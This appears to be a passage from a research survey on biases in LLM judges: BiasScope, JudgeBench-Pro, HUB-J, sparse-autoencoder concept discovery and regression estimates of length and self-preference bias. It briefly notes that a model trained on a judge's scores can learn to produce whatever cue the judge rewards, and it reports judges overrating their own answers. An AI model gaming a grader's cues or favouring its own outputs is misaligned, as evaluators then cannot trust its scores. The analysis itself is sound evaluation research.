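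Agreement between judges was low. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.08 between crowd workers and experts, about 0.1 between GPT-4 and either group, and 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1. The judge models are long out of date, but the human results still matter because anyone building a benchmark with people as the standard has to choose which people to use.

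### Agreement with people or independence from the cue

Brocai and Becker argue that the central question is whether a judge produces the same ranking as people do. This standard suits tasks in which the judge stands in for a human audience. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of rating whether an explanation is helpful to a lay reader, where the judge should take tone and style into account. If readers dislike angry explanations, a judge that ignored anger would predict their ratings badly. Measuring agreement with people also doesn't require deciding in advance which features are irrelevant.

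*Inside the Unfair Judge* compares LLM judges with human raters to separate bias from sound use of evidence. Some of the notes it adds to answers carry information, such as "[citation needed]" tags and a remark that no source supports the claims, which lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave by 0.79 points. The paper argues that the judge's reaction would be rational if competent raters also marked these answers down. The raters hardly did, so it counts the drop as bias. But the raters were comparing two versions of the same text, so they had little reason to use the note as evidence.

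The main objection to using human judgments as the standard is that people make mistakes too. A judge that matched Wu and Aji's crowd workers would let major falsehoods pass, and one that matched Ding and colleagues' participants would reward random citations. In the CoBBLEr study, people also sided with an invented majority in nearly half the pairs. Even expert ratings may measure the wrong thing. Brocai and Becker point out that teachers' opinions of a text's readability are not the same as how well students understand it.

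Independence from the cue avoids these problems. It needs no raters and can reveal faults that judges share with people. It is also the safer standard for training, because a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce whatever cue the judge rewards, even one that human readers would also reward. But someone has to decide beforehand that the cue is irrelevant, and if that decision is wrong, the test penalises judges for responding to a relevant difference.

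A judge can therefore pass one standard and fail the other. Independence is clearly the right standard for a swapped order or an invented majority, because neither is evidence of an answer's quality, even though both also sway people. For tone, the choice depends on whether the judge is meant to assess how people will receive an answer or only whether it is correct. Neither standard works well for citations, because a good judge should respond to whether the source exists and supports the claim, rather than trust any source as some readers do or ignore sources altogether. Testing this requires real and invented citations on the same answers, and a judge that can look them up.

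## Finding biases that are not on a fixed list

A fixed list can measure only the biases that its authors thought of. Three methods from 2026 depend less on knowing the biases in advance. BiasScope looks for new biases in a judge's mistakes, HUB-J looks for them in disagreements between judges and people, and a regression method estimates preferences from verdicts that a developer already has.

### How BiasScope proposes and tests a bias

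*BiasScope* uses two models, the judge under test and a stronger "teacher", Qwen2.5-72B. The search starts from seven known biases, such as length and authority bias, and runs for up to four rounds:

1. The teacher takes the 2,985 answer pairs of RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer in each so that it displays one of the known biases, picked at random.
2. The judge compares each pair and explains its verdict. Only the pairs on which it chose the worse answer stay in the search.
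3. The judge explains its mistaken reasoning in more depth.
4. The teacher reads each pair with this explanation and names a bias that could account for the mistake. It then merges similar names and drops any that are already on the list.
5. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers of JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong.
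6. If the judge's error rate is higher on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the candidate joins the list, and the next round starts from the longer list.

The third step assumes that a judge defending a mistake will reveal more of its preferences. It slightly raised the number of accepted biases, from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 43 to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The method accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open judges. The new ones include novelty bias, a preference for unusual information, and exact match bias, a preference for answers that repeat the wording of a source. On average, the accepted biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

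The number of biases found fell from 48 to 19 as the Qwen2.5 judges grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which the paper takes as a sign that stronger judges are more stable. But the number also depends on the search. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search found 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. In another experiment, it found 12 biases in Mistral 7B using a quarter of a dataset and 27 using all of it.

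### What the accepted biases are worth

The test in the last step accepts any rise in the error rate, however small. For Qwen3-8B, a candidate called "moral licensing" passed with an error rate of 37.1%, against 36.7% on the unchanged pairs, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unchanged pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round. Even a candidate with no systematic effect changes some verdicts, so it has roughly an even chance of raising the error rate and passing. The average rise of 6.9 points is also somewhat too high because it leaves out the candidates that failed. Still, 12 of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases raised its error rate by about 4 to 10 points, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

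Length explains much of the effect. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised the error rate from 24.9 to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34.7 to 54.7% for Mistral 7B. When the rewritten answers were cut back to about their original length, the rates fell to 27.9 and 36.1%. The paper stresses that these rates were still above the originals, but on average only about 2 points of the 21-point increase remained. The effect not due to length may be slightly larger than that, since cutting padded answers in the same way lowered the error rate below its original level, perhaps because an answer that stops abruptly looks worse.

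Some of the names also overlap. Qwen3-8B's 14 biases include both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as length bias, which was on the starting list. Some names describe errors that come from limited ability, such as "algorithm misidentification bias", where a judge mistook two simple prime-number programs for a more sophisticated algorithm.

BiasScope reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B has both a "complexity bias" and a "simplification bias". Both may appear because almost any rewrite by a stronger model makes a wrong answer more persuasive. This seems more likely than the judge preferring complex answers to some questions and simple ones to others. A neutral rewrite, which makes the answer neither more complex nor simpler, would test this, but BiasScope does not include one.

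Like CALM's padding test, the search misses biases against a feature, because the teacher rewrites only the worse answer. *BiasScope* also reports that two judges made slightly fewer errors on RewardBench after training on pairs whose worse answers had the features that the discovered biases favor. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar method to reward models. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, selects those that seem unrelated to quality, adds the feature each one describes to worse answers, and retrains the model on the result. As with JudgeBiasBench's training, the model may simply learn that the feature marks a bad answer.

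### JudgeBench-Pro

The *BiasScope* paper also introduces JudgeBench-Pro, a benchmark built from ten biased variants of each of JudgeBench's 620 answer pairs, or 6,200 in total. The variants are based on biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-32B judged each variant with the answers in both orders and chose the worse answer both times on 1,341 of them. Four annotators removed 163 of these because the two answers were equivalent, and the remaining 1,178 make up the benchmark. The rewritten answers are only 8.4% longer than the originals, so length should matter less.

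| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench (%) | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 |

The error rate is 25.9 points higher on average, and the paper concludes that even powerful judges are not robust to bias. But judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, so selecting pairs that mislead one judge would raise the error rates of other judges even if the biases had no effect.

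Suppose that no pair contains a cue, a fifth of the pairs are hard, and any judge gets hard pairs wrong 80% of the time and easy pairs wrong 10% of the time. A judge's overall error rate is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%. Selecting only the pairs that one judge gets wrong twice keeps 64% of the hard pairs (0.8²) and 1% of the easy ones (0.1²), so 94% of the remaining pairs are hard. Another judge will get about 76% of these wrong (0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.1), about three times its usual rate.

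GPT-4o got more than a third of JudgeBench's pairs wrong before any rewriting, so a mistake on a rewritten pair may not be due to the cue. The annotators' check doesn't rule this out, because it confirms only that one answer is still worse. A fair comparison would use the unaltered versions of the 1,178 selected pairs, or all 6,200 variants without the filter. Because of the filter, an error rate above 50% doesn't mean that a judge is worse than a coin toss in ordinary use.

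The ranking of the judges is a little more informative than their error rates, but the filter affects it too. A judge that makes the same mistakes as Qwen3-32B will look worse than an equally good judge that makes different ones. The annotators also used DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to help settle unclear cases, which may have lowered those two judges' error rates.

### Starting from disagreements with people

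BiasScope needs pairs with a known better answer, which are hard to find for open-ended questions. HUB-J, from *Auditing the Judge* (ICML 2026), uses human preferences instead. It collects the cases in which a judge and people prefer different answers and searches them for features that could explain the disagreement.

HUB-J measures the strength of each bias using cases where the judge and people agree. It modifies the input in a controlled way and records how the judge's decisions shift. Because people agreed with the original verdict, a verdict that changes after a superficial edit is more likely to be a mistake. A regression then removes the estimated effect of each bias from the judge's verdicts, with no retraining. *Auditing the Judge* reports that the method found both known and new biases, that judges differed in how susceptible they were, and that the correction consistently reduced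 the number of verdicts that changed because of bias.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, looked for biases that fixed lists miss. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, leaving out questions with a single correct answer. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks such lists down into a few recurring components, to extract 32 features from the differences.

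GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs in which it was strongest. GPT-5 mini checked the descriptions against 100 other pairs per feature, and 18 of the 32 passed. For each feature, Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, separately for people and for each judge. They found several differences:

- All three judges preferred answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty.
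- People were at least 7 percentage points more favourable than the judges to answers that stressed personal growth and resilience over emotions and empathy.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were about 6 points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing it.
- On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured answers that pointed to external resources, which Reddit users rated highly.

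The first of these resembles JudgeBiasBench's concreteness bias, but the others have no counterpart in the three suites. Not all of them are faults, since a developer may well want a judge to favour refusing harmful requests. On the Reddit questions, which covered legal and academic advice, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the judge and the voters probably favoured different qualities.

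Human preferences also can't reveal a bias that people share, such as trust in invented citations. The named features explain only a small part of the verdicts. A model that used the 32 features to predict the judges' choices scored 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Another technique reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of its features had a description that passed the check.

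### Estimating a bias from ordinary verdicts

A developer who evaluates models usually already has thousands of verdicts, along with the length of each answer and the name of the model that wrote it. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also from ICML 2026, estimates judge biases from such data without altering any answer. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out the same approach in detail at the UK AI Security Institute. They use generalised linear models, a family of regressions that can handle choices and ratings as well as ordinary numbers. For length bias, the model is

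Pr(grader g picks the first answer) = σ(β₀ + β₁[pair] + β₂[g] + β₃[g] × L)

The grader g is either a person or an LLM judge, and σ is the function the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a number into a probability. L is the length of the first answer minus the length of the second. β₁[pair] accounts for one of the two models being better on average, and β₀ and β₂[g] account for a general tendency to favour whichever model is listed first. β₃[g] is the length preference of grader g.

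The approach is Bayesian. It starts from a rough assumption about plausible values for each coefficient and updates it with the data to give a range of likely values. It also assumes that the graders' length preferences come from the same distribution, which makes the estimates more stable for graders with few verdicts.

Suppose that two models answer 200 questions, and that one answer in each pair is always 200 tokens longer than the other, with each model writing the longer one half the time. An LLM judge picks the longer answer in 73% of the pairs and a human rater does so in 55%, and neither favours one of the models. The other terms then add up to zero. If L is measured in hundreds of tokens, the judge's coefficient solves σ(2β₃) = 0.73, so

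β₃ = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 2 ≈ 0.50

The human rater's coefficient is ln(0.55 / 0.45) / 2 ≈ 0.10. With 200 verdicts, and ignoring the starting assumption, the 95% interval for the judge's coefficient is about 0.34 to 0.65, so the judge chooses longer answers more often than chance would explain.

To find out whether a judge favours its own model family, Dubois and colleagues model the scores with a separate term for each combination of judge and answering model. Suppose a judge from family A gives model A an average of 8 and model B a 6, while a judge from family B gives both a 7. The judges disagree by 2 points about how far ahead model A is. Neither a real difference between the models nor a lenient judge could cause this disagreement, because both cancel out when the two gaps are compared.

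However, the 2 points don't show which judge is biased. If human raters give the models 8 and 6.5, the first judge exaggerates its family's lead by 0.5 points and the second favours its own family by 1.5 points. Dubois and colleagues look mainly at how one judge scores the two models, which is weaker evidence because the gap between the scores may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

### What the regression must assume about quality

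The length model has no term for the quality of an individual answer, so its length coefficient measures bias only if longer answers are no better than shorter ones after accounting for the average difference between the two models. If the longer answer in the example was better in 73% of the pairs, a judge that ignored length and always chose the better answer would produce the same coefficient of 0.50.

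Comparing the judge with people helps. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, defines length bias as the difference between how often the judge prefers the longer answer and how often people do, which is 18 percentage points in the example. But this assumes that people recognise quality as well as the judge does. If the human raters skimmed the answers and missed what made the longer ones better, an accurate judge would look biased.

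Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put quality into the regression. Three trained raters scored each of 5,364 answers, which nine models had written to 596 prompts, and the same nine models acted as judges. In its simplest form, the regression is

judge's score = β × human score + γ (only if the judge wrote the answer)

In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own. The full version also accounts for lenient judges and for favouritism towards the judge's model family.

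On the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from their own model families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores as the measure of quality. Without them, the regression would have suggested a length bias that these judges did not have, at least relative to people. Dubois and colleagues use only simulated data, so their examples can't show how often this happens in practice.

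Human scores are an imperfect measure of quality, though. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' raters all gave the same score in 81% of cases, but after correction for chance their agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Controlling for a noisy measure removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can look like self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and found similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of other LLM judges.

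Estimates of self-preference also depend on whether the regression allows for differences between judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) first fitted one self-preference coefficient for all ten of its judges, then let the coefficient vary by judge. With the second model, the average self-preference was no longer significant on any quality it measured, because judges differed widely in how they treated their own work. *PRIMEAPE* reports each judge separately. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

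### Compared with perturbation tests

| Method | What it costs | Which biases it can find | Does it show that the feature causes the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation suites such as CALM | New verdicts for every bias and item | Those on the list | Yes, if the cue is the only thing that changes |
| BiasScope | A search, then 620 rewrites and verdicts per candidate | Those that the judge's mistakes suggest and the teacher can name | It shows that the rewrite causes errors, but not which feature of it does |
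| HUB-J | Human preferences, then new verdicts on modified inputs | Those that people don't share | The search doesn't, but the measurement of strength can |
| Bayesian regression | No new verdicts, but human scores of at least a sample | Those that someone has chosen to measure, such as length | No, unless the feature was assigned at random |

BiasScope needs the most computation. Testing Qwen3-8B's 14 accepted biases took about 8,700 rewrites and as many verdicts, not counting the search or the rejected candidates. The paper ran the full search only on small open models because commercial ones would have cost too much. The regression needs far less computation, but a person has to think of each feature before adding it to the formula.

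Ordinary data can show that answer order affects a judge's choices, though it generally can't show causes. Wedgwood and colleagues randomised which answer came first, so quality could not favour either position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer in 61% of pairs, which is direct evidence of position bias. GPT-5.1 did so in 53% and Gemini 3 Flash in 52%.

For other features, a search can suggest possible biases, but confirming them requires a controlled change. For example, GPT-5.1 tends to disfavor legal answers that point to external resources, but those answers may also differ from the rest in many other ways. A test could add a pointer to a legal aid office to the better answer in half of the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half, with an equally long neutral sentence as a control.
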